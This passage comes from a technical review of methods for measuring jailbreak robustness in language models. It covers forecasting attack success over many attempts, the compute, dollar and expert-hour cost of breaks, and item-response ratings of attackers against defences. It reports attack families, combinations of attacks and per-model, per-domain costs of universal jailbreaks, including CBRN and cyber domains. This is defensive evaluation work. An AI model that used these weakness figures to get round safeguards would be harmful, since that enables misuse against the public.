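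A Beta forecast from 64 attempts put the unsolved share at 8.7%, about a third too high. It was also too high for two of the other three sets of results. For the remaining set, it predicted 0.001% when the true figure was about 0.2%. Nearly all of that 0.2% came from a single outlier that no smooth curve would have predicted. The model solved that problem in 13 of 10,000 attempts, but solved every other problem more than 20% of the time.

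Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, had already used the same kind of Beta fit on maths, coding and jailbreak data. This fit predicted better than a straight line fitted to the logarithms, which often gave success rates above 100%. They also suggest making more of the attempts on the hardest requests, since these determine the success rate at large N.

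Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law. He ran up to 10,000 attempts at each of 400 requests on two small open language models, mostly by adding random noise to the numbers that represent the request inside the model. On one of them, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at several hundred, with no sign of settling. Biroli proposes a statistical model with five parameters in which the logarithm of the success probability follows a bell curve across requests. His model and SABER's Beta curve were both fitted to results from up to 100 attempts. Beyond that range, SABER's curve missed the share of requests still unbroken by a factor of about 1.7 on one language model and almost 2 on the other, while Biroli's missed it by a factor of about 1.2 on both.

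Biroli's main judge was poor. When people checked some of the successes it reported on one model, they agreed with only 14%. But his forecasting model also forecast better than the Beta curve with a stricter judge. If the exponent keeps rising, a forecast with a fixed α will overstate how many requests survive, which fits the low forecasts that Feng and colleagues found in their own results.

The number of requests also limits what the curve can show. Once every request but one has broken, the curve depends only on the hardest request, and the unbroken share starts to fall exponentially. Biroli argues that this explains a speed-up that other researchers attributed to the models. In a set of 159 requests, each counts for 0.6 percentage points, so the results cannot distinguish an ASR of 99.9% from 100%.

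### Attackers the forecast does not cover

SABER gives the same attacker more attempts and changes nothing else. It also assumes that each attempt is a separate try. If an attack repeatedly sends the same text to a model with no randomness, all the repeats amount to one attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends checking this by dividing the number of distinct answers to each request by the number of attempts, which should give a result close to 1.

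A better attack raises the success rate at every number of attempts. Hughes and colleagues combined their random changes with a long series of examples in which a model complies with harmful requests. This cut the number of attempts needed to reach an ASR of 74% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from about 6,000 to 274. The examples alone had succeeded on only 6.3% of requests, so testers could not have predicted from the separate results how well the two attacks would work together.

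An attacker who learns from failures also breaks the assumption that each request has a fixed probability of success. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude such attackers from their method. For example, a forecast based on the early attempts of the reinforcement-learning attack on Data Sentinel would have been far too low.

Account bans make it harder to reach a large number of attempts. If a provider closes an account after 50 suspicious messages on average, an attacker needs about 200 accounts to make 10,000 attempts, so ASR@10,000 applies only to attackers who can get that many accounts. Attempts also differ in how much compute and money they take, so two attacks with the same number of attempts may require different amounts of effort.

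The forecast also assumes that the attacker keeps trying the same request. An attacker who would accept any harmful answer can pick a new request at random each time. Feng and colleagues show that the fixed-probability formula is then correct, with p equal to the average over requests. If that average is 5%, such an attacker has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. A developer with millions of users faces a similar problem, because a few unusual requests may be far more likely to succeed than any in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates this risk by extrapolating from the ten test queries most likely to produce the unwanted behaviour.

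### When no attempt succeeds

When every attempt at a request fails, the result is right-censored, meaning it shows only that a break takes more attempts than the tester made. Leaving out such requests would bias the estimate. When Biroli dropped the requests that were too hard to fit individually, Llama-3.1-8B looked easier to break than it was.

If no request breaks, the data cannot determine α, because a very small α and a larger α with a very large β both fit the results perfectly. When ASR@100 is zero, the anchored formula's forecast for 10,000 attempts therefore depends only on the α the evaluator chooses. It predicts an ASR of 0% if α is close to zero and 84% if α is 0.4.

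After n independent failures on one request, the evaluator can still say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n. For example, if p were 3%, an attacker would fail 100 times in a row only about 5% of the time. This is a weak guarantee against an attacker who makes many more attempts, because one with a 3% chance per attempt would almost certainly succeed within 1,000.

Testing more requests helps if they are a random sample of those that matter. Suppose an evaluator makes 100 attempts at each of 159 requests and all 15,900 fail. The evaluator can then be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of such requests would succeed within 100 attempts. Under Singh and Singh's limits, however, the ASR at 10,000 attempts could still be anywhere between 0% and 85%. After T failures and no successes, the upper limit on ASR@N is 1 − 0.05^(N/T). Getting that limit below 5% for 10,000 attempts would take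 about 584,000 such failures.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5 found no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. If these are a fair sample, the same attacks with the same number of attempts would succeed in fewer than 2.3% of similar scenarios. This limit does not apply to other settings. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but the ASR within 200 attempts was 78.6% when it operated a graphical interface.

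The limit also does not apply to other attackers. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about prompt injection, discussed a case in which 6,000 attempts had failed. If these were independent attempts on one target, a similar attempt probably has less than a 0.05% chance of success. Willison still advised against using such a system where an injection could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might succeed.

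## Measuring what a break costs in hours, compute and money

Counting attempts gives each one equal weight, although one may be a line of typed text and another a long computation. Evaluators can instead measure robustness by what an attacker has to spend to achieve a break. The experiments with students at Chalmers did not produce a common unit of effort, and recent studies each use either computation, money or expert time.

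### Compute

Ehghaghi and colleagues count the arithmetic operations that an attack needs. A language model with N parameters performs about 2N operations for each token (a word or part of a word), so processing L tokens takes about 2NL operations. The total covers the target model, the judge and any model that writes the attacks. Calculating gradients for the same tokens adds about 4NL operations.

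The team raised the number of steps allowed per request from one to ten. For each limit of λ steps, it calculated

risk(λ) = share of requests on which the attack succeeds within λ steps,

compute(λ) = average operations per request, counting only up to the first success.

The risk-compute curve plots risk, the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded, against compute. The "compute to 50% risk" is the average compute used by the time the attack has succeeded on half of the requests. The table lists this figure, in trillions of operations, for seven of the models, along with their attack success rate (ASR) by requests after ten steps.

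| Model | Gradient attack, ASR | Gradient attack, compute to 50% risk | Templates, ASR | Templates, compute to 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3 8B, base model | 100% | 59.3 | 100% | 9.2 |
| Tulu3 8B after its first stage of fine-tuning | 31% | Not reached | 50% | 52.4 |
| Tulu3 8B, final version | 54% | 503.6 | 90% | 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 99% | 20.0 | 99% | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73% | 399.7 | 94% | 22.8 |
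| Qwen3 4B | 36% | Not reached | 86% | 21.2 |
| Qwen3 4B with extra safety training | 67% | 189.0 | 83% | 24.5 |

The two Qwen2.5 models have similar ASRs under template attacks, 99% and 94%, but their compute to 50% risk differs by a factor of nearly three. Both attacks on the Tulu3 base model have an ASR of 100%, but the gradient attack needs more than six times as much compute.

Part of the difference between the Qwen2.5 models comes from their size rather than their resistance. The larger one has about 14 times as many parameters, so each answer takes about 14 times as many operations, and an attacker could use far more compute on it with the same number of attempts. On a commercial service, the provider runs the model and charges the attacker by the token. The measure therefore suits an attacker who has a copy of the model better than one who rents access to it.

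Templates needed the least compute of any attack on all nine models that the team attacked directly. An attacker who wants to save compute would therefore use them, so the hundreds of trillions of operations that the gradient attack needs on some of these models offer little protection. With templates, reaching 50% risk took 8.2 to 52.4 trillion operations. Tulu3 after its first stage of fine-tuning took the most compute to break, and the later stages roughly halved the amount needed.

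"Not reached" is a right-censored result. Ehghaghi and colleagues record it as infinity, but it means only that the attack did not reach 50% success within ten steps. On Qwen3 4B, the gradient attack had succeeded on 36% of requests when the test stopped, and it might have reached 50% soon afterwards or never.

Comparing models at a single level of compute can also mislead. Against the attack that rewrites its prompts, the ordinary Qwen3 4B was more robust than the safety-trained version at low levels of compute and less robust at high levels. The compute needed also depends on the topic. Template attacks took about five times as much compute to reach 50% risk on the safety-trained version for harassment as for cybercrime.

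The absolute totals are hard to reconcile with the method. The published formula and text lengths imply that a single gradient step on an 8-billion-parameter model takes at least about 170 trillion operations, but the total for the Tulu3 base model is 59.3 trillion. The ratios between models and attacks are probably more reliable.

These attacks take little time or compute. A run of the template attack on 200 requests took half an hour to an hour on one GPU, or 9 to 18 seconds per request. A defence that made the attack take five times as long would add about a minute per request.

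### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI's figure of more than $14,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which tested four flagship models in July 2026. The team collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. A program combined them at random into 1,000 static candidate attacks, and one experienced red-teamer specified another 500.

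The test used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Trying every candidate on every request would have taken more than two million attempts across the four models, so the team first tried each candidate on eight requests per domain and kept it for a domain if it succeeded on at least half. The team then tried the remaining candidates on 24 different requests with the same pass mark, and tried those that passed on all 72. The team called a candidate a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

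| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert candidates | Average cost per jailbreak found by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Timm and colleagues calculated the averages of $58 and $278 by dividing what they spent on each model by the number of jailbreaks they found. These averages are for an attacker who picks candidates at random. On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random candidates worked, compared with 77% of the expert's. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 1.8% and 46%. An attacker with the expert's judgement would therefore need far fewer candidates, but the team published no dollar figures for that case.

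Expertise changed the resources needed for a break more than it changed where the models were weak. Across the ten combinations of these two models and five domains, the success rates of the random and expert candidates had a rank correlation of 0.93. Random search can therefore show where a model is weak, even though it overstates the resources a skilled attacker would need.

### From an average to the cost of the first break

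A real attacker may need only one universal jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also modelled the cost of finding the first. Their imaginary attacker works through the candidates for one domain in random order:

1. The attacker screens a candidate on eight requests and keeps it if it succeeds on at least four. A candidate that works on 75% of requests passes this screen 97% of the time, and one that works on 20% passes 6% of the time.
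2. The attacker confirms each survivor on 103 requests, including the first eight, and accepts it if it succeeds on at least 75% of them. A sample of 103 is large enough, by a standard calculation, to tell a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time.
3. The attacker stops at the first candidate that passes both tests.

No domain had 103 requests, so the team calculated each candidate's chance of confirmation from its measured success rate, after lowering the weaker candidates' rates. Under the team's settings, a candidate that had succeeded on 70% of requests has about a 1% chance of confirmation, compared with about 37% at a 75% success rate and 97% at 80%.

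The expected cost is

c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × V/W × D.

Here c is the average price of one attempt and s is the average chance that a candidate passes the screen, so the bracket is the average number of attempts per candidate. V is the number of candidates in the pool, and W is the number expected to pass both tests. V/W is the average number of candidates the attacker tries before finding one that works. D is a correction for near-duplicates.

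Suppose an attempt costs 3 cents, candidates pass the screen 10% of the time on average, and 20 of 1,000 candidates are expected to pass both tests. The attacker tries 50 candidates at 17.5 attempts each, which costs about $26. If D is 2, the estimate doubles to about $53.

To calculate D, the team measured how far each pair of candidates overlaps, as the number of techniques they share divided by the number that appear in either. If candidate u has a chance w_u of passing both tests and ρ_uv is its overlap with candidate v, then

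D = (sum of w_u × w_v × ρ_uv over all pairs) / (sum of w_u² over all candidates),

where the pairs include each candidate with itself. Ten equally good candidates with nothing in common give a D of 1, and ten with identical techniques give a D of 10.

This correction is debatable. Someone drawing at random from a pool with ten working candidates will find one just as soon whether or not the ten are similar. The correction makes more sense as an allowance for luck in assembling the pool. If all ten depend on one idea, another pool might have contained none of them. The correction raises the estimated price, which makes the model look safer.

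These are the modelled costs of a first universal jailbreak.

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | More than $14,200 | More than $14,200 |
| Biological | More than $14,200 | More than $14,200 | More than $14,200 | More than $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | More than $14,200 | More than $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | More than $14,200 | More than $14,200 |
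| Cyber | $206 | $581 | More than $14,200 | More than $14,200 |

The modelled cost and the average cost can point to different domains as a model's weakest. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, lists cyber as Grok 4.5's weakest domain, with an average cost of $24. In the modelled costs, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok broke. This may be because many of its cyber jailbreaks were near-duplicates or only just reached 75%, as the cost model gives less credit for both. A "cost to jailbreak" quoted from this test is therefore ambiguous unless the writer specifies which of the two figures it is.

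The cost of a break also depends on the attacker's procedure. An attacker who skips the screen and tests every candidate on 103 requests would pay $719 to $954 for Grok, depending on the domain, and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini, about five to eleven times the cost with screening. Timm and colleagues varied the size and pass mark of the screen and most of their other assumptions, and the order of the models never changed, so their ranking is much more robust than their dollar amounts.

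### How the judge affects the price

Three automated evaluators decided whether each attempt had succeeded, and all three had to agree. Timm and colleagues compared their verdicts with human labels on 600 answers, then had people recheck the answers where verdict and label differed, without seeing the earlier verdicts. Measured against the reviewed labels, the evaluators counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. These rates were 2.9% and 28.5% under the initial labels.

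The judge missed some real successes, which makes the 75% threshold stricter than it looks. If its errors fell evenly on all candidates, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology, where the judge missed a third of real successes, even a jailbreak that always worked would score only 67% on average. Hundreds of candidates passed, so the errors cannot be that even, perhaps because answers from the strongest jailbreaks are easier to recognise. Still, the judge's errors may partly explain why no biological jailbreaks were found for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the figure of "more than $14,200" is least convincing in those two cases.

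Judge error is a less likely explanation for the zeros recorded for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The labelled answers included 100 from an earlier Claude model and 100 from GPT-5.5, and after the review, people found no successful jailbreaks among them. These were older models, but the result gives no sign that the judge was missing many successes against the two developers' safeguards.

### What "more than $14,200" means

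When the search finds nothing, W is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues therefore replace W with 3, using the rule that puts an upper limit of 3/n on the success rate after n failures. After 1,000 random candidates with no success, an evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of such candidates work, and that an attacker would have to try more than 333 on average to find one that does.

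The bound applies to the average cost, and a lucky attacker can pay much less. If the average were exactly $14,200, roughly one attacker in ten would succeed after spending a tenth of that. Timm and colleagues write that they are 95% confident an attacker "will have to spend" at least $14,200, which is a stronger claim than the calculation supports.

The published bound of $14,200 may also be too high for an attacker who screens candidates, since it is the same with and without the screen. By the formula, an attacker whose candidates all fail the screen makes eight attempts on each instead of 103, which would lower the bound to about $1,100. The $14,200 bound is also the same for all four models, although attempts on them are unlikely to cost exactly the same. It seems to be a common ceiling that assumes almost full testing of every candidate.

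Even a correctly calculated bound would apply only to attacks that the same program might have drawn. The program drew 1,000 random candidates from the more than 100 million combinations that the 67 techniques allow, so the bound does not cover a technique outside the 67 or an attacker who adapts. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because they are expensive, though they noted that these can be particularly effective against the most robust targets, where static attacks tend to stop making progress. The bound therefore omits the attacks that matter most for the two models it describes. UK AISI's testers, who did adapt, broke GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards in every round.

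Prices like these also leave out the work of building FAR.AI's toolkit. An attacker without it would have to collect the techniques and write the program. Timm and colleagues therefore recommend using the figures to compare models, not as absolute prices.

Grok's average cost over the five domains is unknown because the biological cost is right-censored, with no known upper limit. Its median is $164 as long as the biological cost is above that amount. Leaving out the biological domain would lower the median to $150 and make Grok look slightly easier to break than the full data suggest. If more than half of the domains were censored, we would know only a lower bound for the median, as for the average.

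### Hours of expert time

The UK AI Security Institute measures robustness by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. The first took ten minutes to break and the second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

The two times cover different kinds of work. The experts broke the first model with an attack that was already public, so the ten minutes exclude the time its inventor spent developing it. For the second model, they had to develop a new attack. The 40-fold difference shows that the easy public attack was no longer enough, but it does not measure how much harder the second model would have been to break for someone starting from nothing on both. It also rests on one search per model, and another expert might have been several times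 faster or slower.

The time it takes to break a model can vary almost as much by topic and developer as it does over six months of progress. Davies, who leads the institute's red team and calls time to attack "a pretty rough metric", described a model that took about five hours to break on biological misuse and ten minutes on other harmful requests. Recent models from different developers took from about 30 minutes to five hours.

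Later times have stayed in the range of hours. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), published in May, the team got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, and its jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 often took only hours. These results concern cybersecurity, so they do not extend the biological comparison. The testers had also improved. Davies said his team developed more sophisticated attacks whenever the defenders made progress. If a team becomes twice as fast, a defence must become twice as hard to break for the time to stay the same.

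### Thousands of hours against one type of filter

Anthropic's tests of its Constitutional Classifiers involved many more people. These filters screen a model's inputs and outputs for help with weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes the first stage, in which the company invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In the second stage, a public demonstration in February 2025, anyone could attack an improved version. The figures for the demonstration come from Anthropic's web page on Constitutional Classifiers.

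| | Prototype | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Two months | Seven days |
| Active participants | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Questions to answer | Ten | Eight |
| Participants who got answers to all of them | None | Four |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, and one borderline case |

The researchers estimated the total hours participants spent on the prototype by counting the periods in which each participant used it, then calibrating the result against hours that participants reported in surveys. Their 90% confidence interval runs from 3,242 to 7,417 hours, and they warn that the self-reports may have made the estimate too high.

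The hours alone do not show that the prototype was stronger. If both systems had been equally hard to break, and breaks came at a constant rate, a single universal jailbreak would have had a 44% chance of occurring in the demonstration rather than in the prototype test. Other differences between the tests matter more. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary users' traffic, which made it too strict to sell, while the improved version refused barely more than an unfiltered model. Participants in the demonstration could also have each answer graded automatically, whereas those attacking the prototype were mostly allowed one resubmission after feedback.

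The definition of a break also affected the result. One report on the prototype seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it depended on a software error that let through some text after the filter had flagged it. The researchers excluded it because the filter itself had worked. An attacker would still have had the answers, so a claim about the whole system should include such a case.

In the demonstration, nobody answered all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. If Anthropic had stopped after five days, it would have reported thousands of hours of testing and no breaks. The participants had needed time to learn, and Anthropic had announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day.

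Dividing the totals by the number of people gives an average of about 26 hours each for the prototype and 11 for the demonstration. The 2026 paper *Constitutional Classifiers++* suggests that many participants stopped too early, since successful attackers in the four later tests it covers typically reported spending about 30 hours or more.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks that answered all eight questions | Reported time to find them |
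|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours on average for the four |
| One filter that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours for the one |
| Two filters in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | None at full detail | 33 hours on average for the five |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | None | 30 hours |

The researchers tested the production system for an estimated 1,736 hours. They compared the systems mainly by high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries, because the number of breaks and the time of the first one depend heavily on how much testing each system received. By that measure, the production system is the strongest, with 0.005 per thousand compared with 0.019 for the separate filters. But its rate is based on one vulnerability. If the two systems were equally easy to break, there would still be about a 15% chance that at most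 one of their 14 vulnerabilities would be found in the production system, because it received far fewer queries.

Systems can also rank differently by queries than by hours. The single filter and the pair in sequence had almost the same number of vulnerabilities per query, but the reported times were shorter for the pair. Between those tests, the company had changed the prizes and half of the questions, and had given participants sample questions with the grading criteria. Participants with better information can find a break sooner even if the system is no weaker.

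The result for the pair of filters holds only for the participants in the bounty programme. Experts outside it found universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and considerable effort. The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that an automated attack later broke a system that human testers had fully broken only once in about 3,700 hours. Those hours measured how long particular people had searched with the methods they knew, so they were not a basis for predicting how long the system would last against a new method. The time needed to run the new attack also excludes the months spent developing it.

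### Using the hours of people who gave up

Publishing each tester's hours, including those of testers who never succeeded, would make this kind of evidence more useful. Suppose ten people attack a system. Two break it after 10 hours, four give up after 15, two break it after 30, and two give up after 40. Four of the ten succeed, which suggests a 40% chance of a break.

That figure treats the testers who left after 15 hours as if they had tried for 30 and failed. Medical researchers have the same problem when patients leave a trial early, and they solve it by calculating survival at each point only among the patients still in the trial. Eight of the ten testers had not broken the system by the 10-hour mark, and two of the four still working had not broken it by the 30-hour mark. The estimated chance that the system withstands a tester for 30 hours is therefore 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, and the chance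 of a break is 60%.

This is the function S(e) that Littlewood and colleagues proposed, with effort measured in hours. It assumes that the people who left would have done as well as those who stayed. If the weakest testers gave up first, the 60% is too high for an average tester, though it may be right for a persistent one.

### What each unit leaves out

| Unit | What it captures | What it leaves out |
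|---|---|---|
| Compute | The size of an automated search, whatever the hardware or its price | The skill that went into the attack, account bans, and who pays for the computation |
| Money | The cost of failed candidates and repeated tests, in a form that can be compared with an attacker's budget | The attacker's expertise, the cost of building the tools, and later changes in price |
| Expert hours | Learning and invention during the test | Differences between experts, earlier work by other people, and machine time |

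The attacker's skill is the hardest omission to correct because a good red-teamer needs fewer candidate attacks, which saves time, compute and money. Converting hours into dollars does not correct for skill. If an expert charges $200 an hour, a seven-hour break costs $1,400, but someone who charges half as much may take ten times as long or never succeed.

Prices also fall without any change in the defence. If the cost of using a model halved every year, an attack that costs $14,200 now would cost about $1,800 in three years, even with the same number of operations. Hours of human work also fall as attackers automate more of the search. Reports should therefore date their prices, because an old price is more likely to be too high than too low.

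The largest omission is often the difference between the cost of developing an attack and the cost of using it. Suppose a toolkit costs $200,000 to build, and using it to find a universal jailbreak costs another $58. The first break costs $200,058. Someone who obtains the toolkit pays $58, and someone who finds the finished jailbreak on a forum pays almost nothing until the developer blocks it. All three figures are correct for the same model, and which one matters depends on whether attackers share their work. Judging whether even the highest figure is high enough also requires knowing what a break is worth to the attacker and how much harm it could do.

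## Estimating attacker strength and defence strength together

Hours, compute and money don't measure an attacker's skill. When several attackers have tested several defences, an evaluator can estimate each attacker's skill and each defence's strength from the results. The method comes from school testing, where a pupil who gets 60% in a hard exam may know more than one who gets 80% in an easy exam. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of pupils and the difficulty of questions together from the pupils' right and wrong answers. In red teaming, attackers can take the place of the pupils and defences the place of the questions.

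### The Rasch model

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest of these models in 1960. It gives each attacker one number, the ability θ, and each defence one number, the difficulty b. If p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − b.

The left side is the log-odds of success. An attacker whose ability equals the defence's difficulty succeeds half the time. The success rate rises to 73% if the attacker's ability is one unit higher and falls to 27% if it is one unit lower.

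Suppose a team of ability −1 succeeds in 12% of its attempts against defence A, and a team of ability +2 succeeds in 40% of its attempts against defence B. The log-odds of 12% are about −2.0, so A's difficulty is −1 + 2.0 = 1.0. The log-odds of 40% are about −0.4, so B's difficulty is 2 + 0.4 = 2.4. The model can then predict the success rates for the two untested pairings, the stronger team against A and the weaker team against B.

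| | Team of ability −1 | Team of ability +2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defence A, difficulty 1.0 | 12% (measured) | 73% (predicted) |
| Defence B, difficulty 2.4 | 3% (predicted) | 40% (measured) |

B is the more robust defence, although its measured ASR is more than three times as high.

The Rasch model assumes that every defence responds equally sharply to a stronger attacker. The two-parameter model drops this assumption by giving each defence a discrimination a as well:

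ln(p / (1 − p)) = a(θ − b).

Suppose two defences both have difficulty 1, but one has a discrimination of 0.5 and the other of 2. The team of ability −1 breaks the first in 27% of attempts and the second in 2%. The team of ability +2 breaks the first in 62% and the second in 88%. The defence with the higher discrimination is better against weak attackers but worse against strong ones, so neither is more robust in general. This cannot happen in the Rasch model, where a defence that is more robust than another against one attacker is more robust against all of them.

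### Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings

Chess ratings use the same formula. The Bradley–Terry model gives each player a strength and makes the log-odds that one player beats another equal to the difference between their strengths. It becomes the Rasch model when the players form two groups, such as attackers and defences, and each player faces only members of the other group. *RankJudge* (2026), for example, applies it to contests between AI judges and the questions they answer.

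*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) converts a strength θ to an Elo rating with the formula 1500 + (400 / ln 10) × θ, so one Rasch unit is about 174 Elo points. On this scale, defence B is about 245 points stronger than defence A. The original Elo method updates both ratings after each game, and *GenAI Arena* (2024) notes that the final ratings then depend on the order of the games. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to all the results at once avoids this.

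A model that both attacks and defends needs two ratings, because it may be good at one and poor at the other. *The Token Games* (2026), in which language models set each other puzzles, estimated each model's strength at setting puzzles separately from its strength at solving them.

### Why the two tests need something in common

The example took the teams' abilities as given, but we can't infer them from the two measured rates. From the 12% rate, we can infer only that A's difficulty is 2.0 units above the first team's ability, and from the 40% rate, only that B's is 0.4 units above the second team's. A would be the harder defence by 1.6 units if the teams were equally able, and B is harder only if the second team is more than 1.6 units stronger than the first.

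Statisticians call this a problem of identification. Different sets of abilities and difficulties predict exactly the same results, so more attempts by the same teams on the same defences would not show which set is right. The problem is just as severe with a single test taker. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) points out that when only one language model answers a set of questions, each question's difficulty is its success rate in another form. Likewise, if one red team tests ten defences, IRT ranks the defences in the same order as their ASRs.

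An evaluator can connect the two tests by having both teams attack a third defence, C. Suppose the first team breaks C in 27 of 100 attempts and the second team in 88 of 100. The log-odds are about −1.0 and 2.0, so the second team is 3.0 units stronger, whatever C's difficulty is. B is therefore harder than A by 3.0 − 1.6 = 1.4 units. If the rates for A and B also come from 100 independent attempts each, the 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from about 0.4 to 2.4 units. With only 25 attempts in each of the four tests, it would run from −0.7 to 3.5, and the evaluator could not tell which defence was harder.

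Defence C serves as a reference defence. A reference defence can also be the breakable system that Kaur recommends as a positive control, or a system with planted weaknesses. A reference attacker that tests both A and B would connect them equally well. In a larger study, the evaluator can draw a line between each attacker and each defence it attacked. If the lines connect all the attackers and defences, directly or through others, all the estimates share one scale. The zero on that scale is arbitrary, so *The Token Games* sets one model's rating to 1000 and measures the others relative to it.

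Without such a connection, the evaluator needs outside information about the attackers, such as the general benchmark scores in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025).

### Crossed designs

One link can put two tests on the same scale, but an error in that link shifts every comparison that relies on it. In a crossed design, every attacker attacks every defence, so each pair has many links.

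Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a design of this kind in *DARWIN*. Their automated attacker chooses from a growing pool of jailbreak strategies, and they repeatedly retrained a guard model on its attacks. They saved copies of both at seven stages as the pool grew from 50 to 200 strategies. They then tested each saved attacker against each saved guard, allowing up to 60 queries per harmful request. An attack succeeded if the guard let through a prompt that kept the original harmful intent. For example, the attacker with 150 strategies succeeded on 84% of requests against the guard saved when the pool had 50.

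If Qi and colleagues had tested each attacker only against the guard from its own stage, a steady ASR could have meant either that neither side had improved or that both had improved equally. The crossed table lets the evaluator measure the attackers' progress against a fixed guard and the guards' progress against a fixed attacker. Qi and colleagues found that later attackers did better against early guards, and that later guards held up better against early attackers.

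They did not fit a Rasch model, but the design would allow a thorough check of one. The model has seven attacker abilities and seven guard difficulties, but the scale's zero is arbitrary, so only 13 numbers need to be estimated. The table has 49 results, which leaves 36 degrees of freedom for testing the model's fit. Testing only 13 suitably chosen pairs would still connect all the attackers and guards, but the model would fit those results perfectly even if it were wrong. Even the full table covers only one family of attackers and guards, which developed in response to each other, so it does not show where an outside attacker would fall on the scale.

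Qi and colleagues also built a fixed set of prompts from 30 strategies in attack families they had kept out of training. The guard let through 54% of these prompts at the first stage and 26% at the last, a rise in difficulty of 1.2 Rasch units. But every guard faced the same prompts, so this is the gain against a static attack. To stand in for adaptive attackers, a reference attacker must be a procedure that adapts to each defence within a set budget. It stops being a fair reference once developers train their defences against it.

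Reference attackers should vary in strength, because an attempt is most informative when its outcome is uncertain. In the two-parameter model, the information from one attempt is a²p(1 − p). An attacker who breaks a defence 1% of the time provides about a twenty-fifth as much information per attempt as one who breaks it half the time. If the set runs from weak to strong, each new defence is likely to be tested by at least one attacker near its own level.

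Evaluators must also be able to rerun the reference attacker unchanged. In *ACEA*, one attacker faced every pair of defence and target, as a reference attacker should. But the platform did not record which model served as each target, so the researchers later had to work this out from request times in a log.

### A simulation in which averages fail

*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026) tested how well IRT corrects for unequal opponents. In one simulation, eight invented security products faced six types of attack, from port scans to operations by hostile states. Only 67% of the product-attack pairs had results. One of the weakest products faced only the three easiest attacks, and the best faced mostly hard ones. The simulation treated the products as test takers and the attacks as questions, but swapping these roles does not change the mathematics.

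Ranking the products by their average detection rate put the third-best first and the second-best fifth. The rank correlation with the true order was 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match. A two-parameter item response theory (IRT) model recovered the true order from the same results in each of 20 runs.

Kang simulated the cybersecurity data with the same two-parameter model that the method then fitted to them. The experiment therefore shows that IRT can correct for unequal opponents when its assumptions hold. It provides no evidence that real attackers and defences satisfy those assumptions, and Kang says the method still needs validation on real results.

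A larger set of Kang's simulations, which varied the share of missing results and the range of difficulty, shows when averages are most misleading. With no results missing, averages ranked the systems well. When 70% were missing at random and difficulties varied widely, the rank correlation was still 0.77. It fell to 0.24 when whether a result was missing depended on difficulty, so that some systems were tested mostly on easy items and others mostly on hard ones. The rank correlation for IRT stayed above 0.99 throughout, as long as each system was tested on at least two items and each item was used on at least three systems. Published red-team results probably resemble the worst case, because the best-known models attract the strongest attackers while many new defences are tested only by their developers.

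### From classifiers to red teams

Researchers have applied IRT to machine learning for about a decade. In 2016, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues treated classifiers as the test takers and the examples they had to label as the questions. That same year, Lalor and colleagues used IRT to build a test of language understanding. Kang's review also covers more recent work. In 2021, Rodriguez and colleagues proposed leaderboards that estimate each question's difficulty and discrimination, and in 2024, Polo and colleagues reproduced full benchmark rankings from as few as 100 questions.

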